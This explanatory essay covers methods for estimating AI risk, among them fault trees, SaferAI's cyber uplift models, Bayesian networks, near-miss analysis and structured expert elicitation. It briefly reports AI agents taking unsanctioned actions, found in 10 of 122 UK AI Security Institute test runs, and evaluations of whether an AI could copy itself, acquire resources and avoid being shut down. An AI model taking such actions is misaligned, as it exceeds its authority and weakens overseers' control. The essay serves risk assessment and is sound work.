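An assessor trying not to understate unknown likelihoods can overcorrect by recording them all as "possible". Every use with a conceivable severe outcome then becomes high-risk. Almost any AI system, even one that summarises meeting minutes, could contribute to a disaster if enough else went wrong. Pilot participants already complained that the criteria for requiring an assessment were so broad that they would effectively capture everything.

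Inflated ratings take attention away from the dangerous cases. Suppose an agency has 40 AI uses, and a thorough assessment of each takes its specialists two weeks. If all 40 are rated high, the specialists have 80 weeks of work, and they will probably get through it by copying paragraphs from one form to the next. The forms then look alike, and approvers learn to sign them without reading them.

The pilot's matrix can produce this error too, even when officers use the bands correctly. It gives the same medium rating to a minutes program with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing severe harm and a switching agent with a 4% chance of causing a deadly blackout. A reviewer with time to read only one of the two assessments could not tell from the ratings which to read.

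## Building a probability from causal steps and near misses

A reviewer could distinguish the minutes program from the switching agent by asking how each could kill people. The minutes program could do so only through a long run of bizarre accidents, while the switching agent could do so in a few steps, most of which engineers have seen happen separately. No AI agent has blacked out a region, but safety checks have let bad commands through, tired engineers have missed alarms, and local faults have spread across overloaded networks. If analysts can estimate how often each step follows from the ones before it, they can multiply those estimates to get a probability for the whole sequence, even though nobody has seen it happen.

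For the grid case, the sequence might run like this:

1. The agent issues a dangerous switching command at some point during the year.
2. The interlock, an automatic check that rejects unsafe breaker movements, lets the command through.
3. The engineer on duty fails to reverse it in time.
4. The fault spreads across the region.
5. The blackout lasts long enough to kill people.

The operator can test the interlock thousands of times on a simulator, time its engineers in drills, and study past faults. It knows least about the first step, because the agent's logs are short and the supplier keeps changing the model.

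Every probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps. Engineers may catch 95% of ordinary switching errors, but the third step concerns only errors that the interlock missed, and those are probably harder to spot.

### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers have two standard ways to diagram such sequences. One is the fault tree, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as a method that starts from an unwanted "top event" and works backward to the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could produce it. Logic gates join the causes. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and two independent causes with probabilities *a* and *b* have a combined probability of *a* + *b* − *ab*.

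Suppose the top event is a dangerous command that takes effect. The agent might issue one because of a software flaw (2% a year) or because an attacker has hijacked it (1%), so the combined probability at the OR gate is 2.98%. If the interlock misses 10% of such commands and the engineer misses 20% of what remains, the probability at the AND gate is about 0.06% a year. A minimal cut set is a set of failures just sufficient to cause the top event. This tree has two, one with the software flaw and one with the hijacking, and both include the failures of the interlock and the engineer. A better interlock would therefore reduce the risk from both causes, while patching the flaw would not reduce the risk from hijacking.

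Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forward from an initiating event, branching at each safeguard or condition according to whether it holds. If a dangerous command has taken effect, the fault might have a 90% chance of staying local and a 10% chance of causing a regional blackout, which might in turn have a 30% chance of killing people. The three possible outcomes are then a local outage (90%), a regional blackout without deaths (7%) and a deadly regional blackout (3%). Multiplying that 3% by the fault tree's 0.06% gives a deadly blackout about once in 56,000 years.

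An event tree also keeps analysts from pairing the consequence of one accident with the likelihood of another. The forty-minute outage in a suburb and the deadly blackout are on separate branches, each with its own probability.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Commercial reactors had run for too few years to supply a base rate for severe accidents, so the team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, derived a probability from failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

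The commission then asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the stated error bounds were in general "greatly understated". Its reasons included thin data and the difficulty of accounting for common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safeguards at once. The panel nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more widely. An analyst can use the method to find which valve matters most to safety, even if the estimated chance of a meltdown could be off by more than a factor of ten.

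AI makes the panel's objections harder to answer. A reactor's designers can list most of the ways its parts fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts cannot assume they have listed a general-purpose AI system's failures in advance, because these systems operate in open-ended settings, have opaque decision logic and can produce errors that look like correct output.

### SaferAI's six steps

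SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published three linked papers in December 2025 that try to adapt these methods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk model needs both causal scenarios and estimates. It treats an AI model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities as an input to a risk estimate, because the score alone does not give the likelihood or size of any harm.

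The procedure comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into measurable factors, and estimate the factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They then choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise, and combine the answers into a distribution of possible harm. The increase in risk over the baseline is the uplift due to AI.

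For cyberattacks, the harm is the expected loss per year in dollars, and it has four factors:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, so their victims lose $10 million a year. If AI let each attacker make 15 attempts a year and succeed 3% of the time, the annual loss would be $22.5 million. Attempts and the success rate would each rise by 50%, and because the two multiply, the loss would rise by 125%.

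*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It splits the chance that an attack succeeds into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and models an attack as succeeding only if every step does. The baseline figures come from sources such as security companies, law enforcement and case studies, and mostly date from before attackers widely used AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model.

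Their indicators were two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) of 40 tasks each. Cybench uses puzzles of the kind found in hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked, for instance, how likely an attacker would be to succeed with help from an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking.

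The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. The panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because even that required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

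The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. Murray and colleagues took all the values in a given draw from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would have been simpler but misleading, because experts tend to report the value they think most likely, which can be far from the average when the range is lopsided.

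### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected loss was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. No single factor drove the results across scenarios, and AI didn't consistently favour either unskilled or skilled attackers in the models. Estimated risk was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

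The two exceptions were espionage by highly capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated loss fell below the baseline. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might slow down or mislead these attackers. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Much of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how a language model expresses uncertainty.

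The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may reflect real uncertainty about more capable AI, or simply that probabilities cannot exceed 100% while quantities have no ceiling. Either way, an assessment limited to probabilities leaves out the factors on which this panel disagreed most.

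On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps compounded, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Since eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts, the published increases may all be too low.

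The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave identical estimates for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and consider the models more suitable for comparisons, such as which attack steps defenders should work on first. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify which estimate they disagree with, which would not be possible with a rating of "moderate".

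The models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, which probably makes the estimates too high. They assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, which probably also makes the estimates too high if safeguards improve.

For harms without precedent, a more important limitation is that the method needs a historical baseline to multiply. Ransomware has one because it has a long and costly history. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if a type of attacker has never attempted a type of attack, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. Multiplying zero still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the absolute numbers directly. The method therefore works better for existing harms that AI makes more common than for new harms that AI makes possible.

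### Wide bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask for less precision in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. In their framework, usually called PRA for AI, assessors search systematically for hazards, trace pathways from the AI system to harms in society, and document their reasoning and uncertainty. They start the search from a list of the system's aspects, such as what it can do and what it has access to, so they are less likely to consider only the accidents that come to mind.

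As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the framework has ten risk levels and uses likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. Its suggested formula multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. An accident such as the blackout would need a different second term, because the agent can issue a bad command without anyone misusing it.

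Such bands avoid the problem with the Australian pilot form, where one band covered everything below 5%. An assessor can record a 1 in 1,000 risk differently from a 1 in 1,000,000 risk without claiming to know either exactly. But bands hide the spread of the estimate unless the assessor is allowed to select several, and the three-factor formula combines many steps into "harm occurs". SaferAI's approach estimates each step separately, which makes it easier to see which step a safeguard would change but requires many more estimates.

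### Bayesian networks

The five-step list for the grid case doesn't account for a heatwave, which could affect several steps at once. It might set off other alarms that distract the engineer, load the network so heavily that faults spread, and make a blackout deadlier because people lose their air conditioning.

Suppose heatwaves cover 10% of the year, and each of these last three steps has a 50% chance of going wrong during a heatwave and a 5% chance at other times. Averaged over the year, each step goes wrong 9.5% of the time, and multiplying the three averages gives a 0.09% chance that all three go wrong. The correct method is to calculate the chance separately for each kind of weather. All three go wrong 12.5% of the time during a heatwave and almost never otherwise, which makes 1.26% overall. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the risk by a factor of about 15.

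A Bayesian network represents such links in a diagram. Each node stands for a variable, such as the weather or the engineer's response, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence comes in, such as a forecast of extreme heat, the software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

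SaferAI uses simple networks of this kind for its attack scenarios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger ones to determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. The paper criticises AI companies' existing cyber thresholds for treating capabilities as either present or absent and for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Its thresholds would instead be probabilities that analysts could monitor, and crossing one could trigger a response such as restricting a model's release.

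Their way of combining expert opinion with data resembles the beta priors described earlier, since it treats an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an engineer puts the interlock's failure rate at 10% and gives this judgment a weight of 20. The judgment then counts as two failures in 20 trials, and 30 real tests without a failure lower the estimate to 2 in 50, or 4%. With a weight of 200, the same tests would lower it only to 8.7%. The weight depends on the expert's own confidence, so a very confident expert's estimate can outweigh a lot of evidence.

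### Dependence and validation

The workshop paper on open problems, published in September 2026, compares these proposals and draws on a meeting of 22 experts. Its authors think none of the three approaches is ready for routine use, and their view is more credible because they include people who developed each one.

Dependence between factors can make a probability built from causal steps hard to estimate. Five factors form ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten factors form 45, yet most current models assume no correlations. That assumption is particularly doubtful for AI, because capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at one step of an attack is probably better at the others. But modelling the correlations requires more numbers that nobody has measured. In a Bayesian network, a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows. A standard network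 also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Validation is harder still. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, which the risk models are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues recommend partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, compare several models built on different assumptions, or run trials on single steps, such as whether novices complete a hacking task more often with AI than without it. If two models give different estimates of a risk's size but the same ranking of possible safeguards, a manager may have enough information to act.

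Another problem is that the chosen scenarios may cover only some of the ways a harm could happen. In that case, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. A low total may simply mean that the analysts thought of few scenarios, which is a serious weakness when someone wants to use that total to declare a system safe.

### Near misses

Events in which most of the steps happened are one source of evidence about those steps. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The staff noticed after about twenty minutes and stopped the leak. Eighteen months later, the equivalent valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the staff misread the signs for hours, and part of the core melted. The Lewis panel had recommended that regulators analyse such precursors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme to do so in 1979.

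Precursor analysis takes the failures in a near miss as given and estimates the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed. Adding these probabilities across all near misses and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate.

Suppose the grid operator learns of four unexplained breaker movements in the 20 system-years. Three happened on quiet spring nights, and its engineers judge that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a deadly blackout. The fourth happened on a hot afternoon, and they put its chance at 1 in 50. Adding the four chances gives 0.0203, and dividing by 20 gives about 0.1% a year. This estimate uses far more information than "no blackouts in 20 years", which was compatible with anything up to 14% a year. However, it depends almost entirely on the fourth event. If the engineers had put that event's chance at 1 in 500, the estimate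 would have been nearly nine times lower.

The estimate will also be too low if nobody reported some of the near misses, or if whatever moved the breaker could also have disabled an alarm. A type of accident that has never begun leaves no precursors to analyse.

The AI incidents of 2026 can be analyzed this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 122 runs, of which 10 contained unsanctioned actions. That is a rate of 8.2%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 4% to 15% from sampling error alone.

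The figure of 10 in 122, or about 8%, is a reasonably good estimate of how often unsanctioned actions occur, but it provides almost no information about how often they would lead to catastrophe. An unsanctioned action is at most the first step of an accident, and most such actions could do little damage even if nobody stopped them. To estimate the rate of catastrophe, an analyst would also need the chance that each action could have led to one and that every remaining barrier would have failed. If that chance averaged 1 in 10, the rate would be 0.8% per run. If it averaged 1 in a million, the rate would be about 1 in 12 million.

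The figure is also per run, so converting it to a yearly rate requires the number of comparable runs in actual use. Evaluators often choose situations where they expect problems, so the rate in ordinary operation may differ, and repeated runs of one model on similar tasks are not independent. Still, a developer who claimed that its agents almost never exceed their instructions would have to explain why those 10 runs were unrepresentative. The grid operator could use the count as a reason to test the first step of its sequence on its own network, with the breakers disconnected.

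### The grid case in five steps

Suppose the operator has no near misses to analyse, and its engineers can say only that each of the five steps has a probability between 0.05 and 0.5. Multiplying the five lowest values gives a blackout probability of about 1 in 3 million a year, and multiplying the five highest gives about 1 in 32. The tenfold uncertainty about each step therefore produces a 100,000-fold uncertainty about the probability of a blackout.

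A single "middle" estimate would not help much, because there are several ways to calculate one from the same engineers' judgments. The ordinary midpoint of each range is 0.275, which gives a 0.16% chance of a blackout. The geometric midpoint, which is equally far from both ends in proportional terms, is 0.158, which gives a 0.01% chance. The second figure is right at the 1 in 10,000 limit that a regulator might set, while the first is about 16 times higher.

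A Monte Carlo simulation would give a narrower range, since the five estimates are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent and each estimate is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 900. But if the same engineers tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, the errors are correlated and the 90% range widens to between 1 in 1.8 million and 1 in 57. The average risk also rises, from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 370. The Lewis panel's complaint about understated error bounds applies to any operator who reports the narrow range without defending the assumption of independence.

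The operator can't yet tell from the breakdown whether the agent is safe enough, but can use it to decide what to test. Showing directly that the blackout rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 system-years, but the operator can run 3,000 dangerous commands through the interlock in a few days. If the interlock blocks them all, its failure rate is below 0.1% by the rule of three. With the other four steps each at their worst value of 0.5, the chance of a deadly blackout is at most about 1 in 16,000 a year, which meets the limit.

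The best argument for splitting a harm into steps is that it replaces an impossible test with a feasible one. In this case, that depends on the 3,000 test commands resembling those the agent would issue in a real emergency, and on every route to a blackout passing through the interlock.

### When the model is wrong

Such conditions are easy to forget once the calculation has produced a number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

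P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose further tests lower the operator's estimate to 1 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the causal model is seriously wrong, and a 1% chance of a deadly blackout each year if it is, the risk from model error alone is 1 in 10,000 a year. The total risk is then about a hundred times the operator's estimate, and lowering that estimate to 1 in a billion would hardly change the total.

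A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. They divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was about twice as powerful as their highest prediction. The equivalent for the grid operator would be a route to a blackout that is missing from the tree.

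Longer chains of reasoning have more places for errors. One safety analysis for a particle collider put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake per step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the stated risk. The collider had already been running for five years when two researchers found an important gap in the case for its safety. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist later put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a newer collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That figure may well be correct if the physics behind it is, but no one can be sure enough of the physics to justify odds that small.

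Ord and colleagues argue that correcting for an unknown error will almost always raise an estimate that is already close to zero, because the true risk can hardly be any lower. The adjustment matters only for such estimates. If the operator's model had given 3%, the same allowance for error would have changed the result by 0.02 percentage points.

Another worry is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it. The risks in the grid case aren't balanced in this way, because the agent's commands move real breakers and everyone agrees on how that could cause a blackout.

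The weakest point of the argument is the probability of disaster if the model is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. For the grid case, a reasonable choice is the estimate the operator would have used without the model, which was the Jeffreys estimate of 2.4% a year from the 20 clean years. With a 1% chance that the model is flawed, the overall risk cannot be much below 1 in 4,000 a year, however small the model's own estimate is. In general, a causal model with a 1% chance of being useless can lower an earlier estimate by a factor of about 100 at most.

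To get below that, the operator needs a second argument that would hold even if the first failed. For example, it could install a mechanical limit on how many breakers the agent can open in an hour. If the limit has a 5% chance of being inadequate, independently of any flaw in the causal model, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.05%. If the risk of a blackout in that case is 1%, the total risk falls to about 6 in a million. But if the operator used the same simulator to choose the limit and build the causal model, one flaw in the simulator could invalidate both arguments, and the risk would be back near 1 in 10,000.

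## Asking experts for probabilities

Some numbers in a causal model come from tests, and the rest have to come from experts. The operator can measure how often its interlock blocks a bad command, but it has to ask engineers who know the network how likely a local fault is to spread across the region on a hot afternoon. It could also skip the causal steps and ask them directly for the probability of a deadly blackout. Either way, the figure depends on whom the operator asks, how it words the question and how it combines the answers.

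Without an agreed procedure, experts' estimates can span the full range of probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). These experts were not all answering the same question over the same time period, so some of the disagreement may be about what the question meant.

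An opinion survey at least fixes the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. This is useful for learning what the profession believed in late 2023, but each respondent answered only once, without seeing the others' evidence.

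Structured expert elicitation aims instead to get the best available estimate of a quantity from a small group of specialists. The organiser defines the quantity precisely enough for an outsider to judge the outcome later. The experts give private estimates with reasons, examine each other's reasons and revise their estimates, and the organiser combines the results by a rule chosen beforehand. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and recommended that researchers use such procedures more widely. It also found that people who study existential risk often quote figures from poorly executed exercises even when sounder ones exist.

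### Delphi and IDEA

The oldest of these procedures is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND, an American defence research institute. In 1951 they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut US munitions production by a given amount. The experts answered questionnaires separately, received feedback drawn from the group's replies, and answered again over several rounds. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

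Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict a famous one. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and nobody could check the RAND panel's final figures. An expert who moves towards the group may have learned from it or just given in.

The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates and drops the pressure to agree. Its name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the background evidence, and privately gives a first estimate.
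2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts compare their evidence and their readings of the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

Murray and colleagues followed this protocol for their ransomware panel and describe it as a modified Delphi approach.

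IDEA also has a standard four-step way of asking for a quantity. Suppose the operator wants to know how many dangerous commands, out of 100 that get past the interlock, its engineers would fail to reverse in time. The facilitator asks for the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then the best estimate, and finally how confident the expert is that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest. Considering both extremes first makes experts less likely to fix on a middle value and add a little on each side.

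One engineer might give a lowest estimate of 5, a highest of 30, a best estimate of 12, and 60% confidence that her range contains the true value. To compare her range with those of colleagues who chose other confidence levels, the facilitator rescales every range to a common level, such as 80%. For hers, this means multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of roughly 3 to 36. When experts are estimating the probability of a single event, facilitators normally don't ask for a confidence level, because no later observation could show whether a range of probabilities contained the true one.

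Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question on epidemiologists and ecologists in 2010. The experts gave ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time but did so 68% of the time. They were overconfident, though less so than experts in earlier studies that used other formats.

### Cooke's classical model

Neither procedure gives the operator a way to judge whose estimate deserves more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts to find out. In his classical model, each expert answers calibration questions whose answers are known to the organiser but not to the experts. For each question, the expert gives a value she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low.

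These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into the bins in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Cooke measures the gap between those proportions (*p*) and the observed ones (*s*) as

I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. For *N* questions, it comes from comparing 2*N* × I(*s*, *p*) to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

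An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score, for informativeness, rises as the ranges narrow. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The organiser can also set a calibration cut-off and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

Suppose two of the operator's engineers answer ten calibration questions, and the second gives much narrower ranges.

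| | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Engineer A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 99.5% |
| Engineer B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.5% |

Engineer B is twice as informative as Engineer A, but six of his ten ranges did not contain the true value, and his calibration score is almost 400 times lower. If A puts the annual chance of a blackout at 0.3% and B puts it at 20%, their average is about 10% with equal weights and 0.4% with Cooke's weights.

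Ten questions therefore changed the estimate by a factor of 25, so it matters whether the scores predict anything. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 commissioned studies, calculating performance weights from some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and informativeness, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. The gain came from informativeness. The performance-weighted panels gave much narrower distributions on the held-back questions but were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. An assessor who mainly fears being overconfident about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer equal weights.

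### Calibration questions for an AI catastrophe

Cooke's model assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the question that matters. Volcanologists can base their calibration questions on past eruptions, but there are too few past AI catastrophes to do the same for AI.

The operator can get reasonably close by testing its engineers on separate steps of the causal model. The engineers could estimate how many of 500 dangerous commands the interlock blocked in a simulation they haven't seen, or how long colleagues took to notice a false alarm in a drill. For AI risks in general, organisers could ask about unpublished evaluation results, the number of incidents in the coming year, or benchmark scores due within months. These questions all test knowledge of ordinary AI development, so they give little indication of who is right about the rare case in which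 every safeguard fails.

Small probabilities are also hard to calibrate. An expert who gives 100 different accidents a 1 in 1,000 chance each of happening in a year will probably see none of them in the first year. If the true chance of each were ten times higher and the accidents were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none. She would need to make a few thousand such forecasts before anyone could tell from her record whether her judgment was good or complacent.

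### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply structured methods to these risks ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the institute brought together 169 participants. About half were specialists in the relevant fields, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions. They forecast alone, then in groups of their own kind, and then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went.

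The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to award a prize for accuracy, so for those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. This encourages people to understand opposing views, but it can't reward them for being right when everyone else is wrong.

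The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the two groups were meant to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce agreed estimates, but they failed to converge after four months of paid argument. An assessor who wanted one probability for extinction would still have had to choose between two that differed by a factor of eight.

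### Skeptics and concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to find out why the groups disagreed. It recruited 11 "AI skeptics", mostly superforecasters, and 11 "AI concerned" participants, all domain experts. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

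The median skeptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%, a 250-fold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute reported final medians of 0.12% and 20%, still about a 170-fold difference. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so these ratios don't measure the spread of opinion among experts in general.

Rosenberg (2025) later published the results in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents do research together. The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates. An organisation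 that waits for the experts to agree before making its own estimate may therefore wait a long time.

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years. The concerned participants gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. The skeptics evidently thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected change to take longer and distinguished more sharply between a bad future and the end of humanity. A form that omits the period or defines the harm loosely will hide such differences or create false ones.

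### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models went on to achieve:

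| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 surprised them even more. The experts had given it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

One surprise would prove little, because events with a 9% probability do happen. Several surprises in the same direction suggest that both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. But all four results depended on the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

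A person who put the risk low partly because they expected slow progress should now raise their estimate. But faster progress doesn't by itself show that advanced AI would kill people, so the superforecasters' 0.38% isn't necessarily too low. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk, so weighting forecasts by accuracy on those 38 questions would do little to settle whether 0.38% or 3% is the better figure.

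### AI and human-caused epidemics

A conditional forecast handles surprises about progress better because it separates when a capability will arrive from what would follow. The institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 experienced forecasters. They estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, first under current conditions and then assuming AI had reached certain capabilities.

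The median expert put the existing risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if companies that make synthetic DNA also had to screen their orders and customers, and AI developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against users who try to get around the restrictions.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The researchers then tested existing models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached it by April 2025. Because the experts had already forecast the risk if AI reached this level, readers could raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% without asking the experts again.

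These numbers are still opinions, and an AI that does well on a written test of laboratory problem-solving may help an untrained person in the lab less than the experts assumed. The estimate for safeguards also assumes that they work as described, but real screening would miss some orders. Even so, the study gives decision makers an estimate of how much the safeguards would help, which a single probability of catastrophe can't provide. The experts judged that the safeguards would remove over 90% of the increase in risk due to AI.

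### Spreading points over levels of harm

The epidemic study fixed the size of the harm in advance, whereas the research group MIT FutureTech let it vary in a Delphi study of 24 AI risks. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They considered a business-as-usual scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and one in which organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

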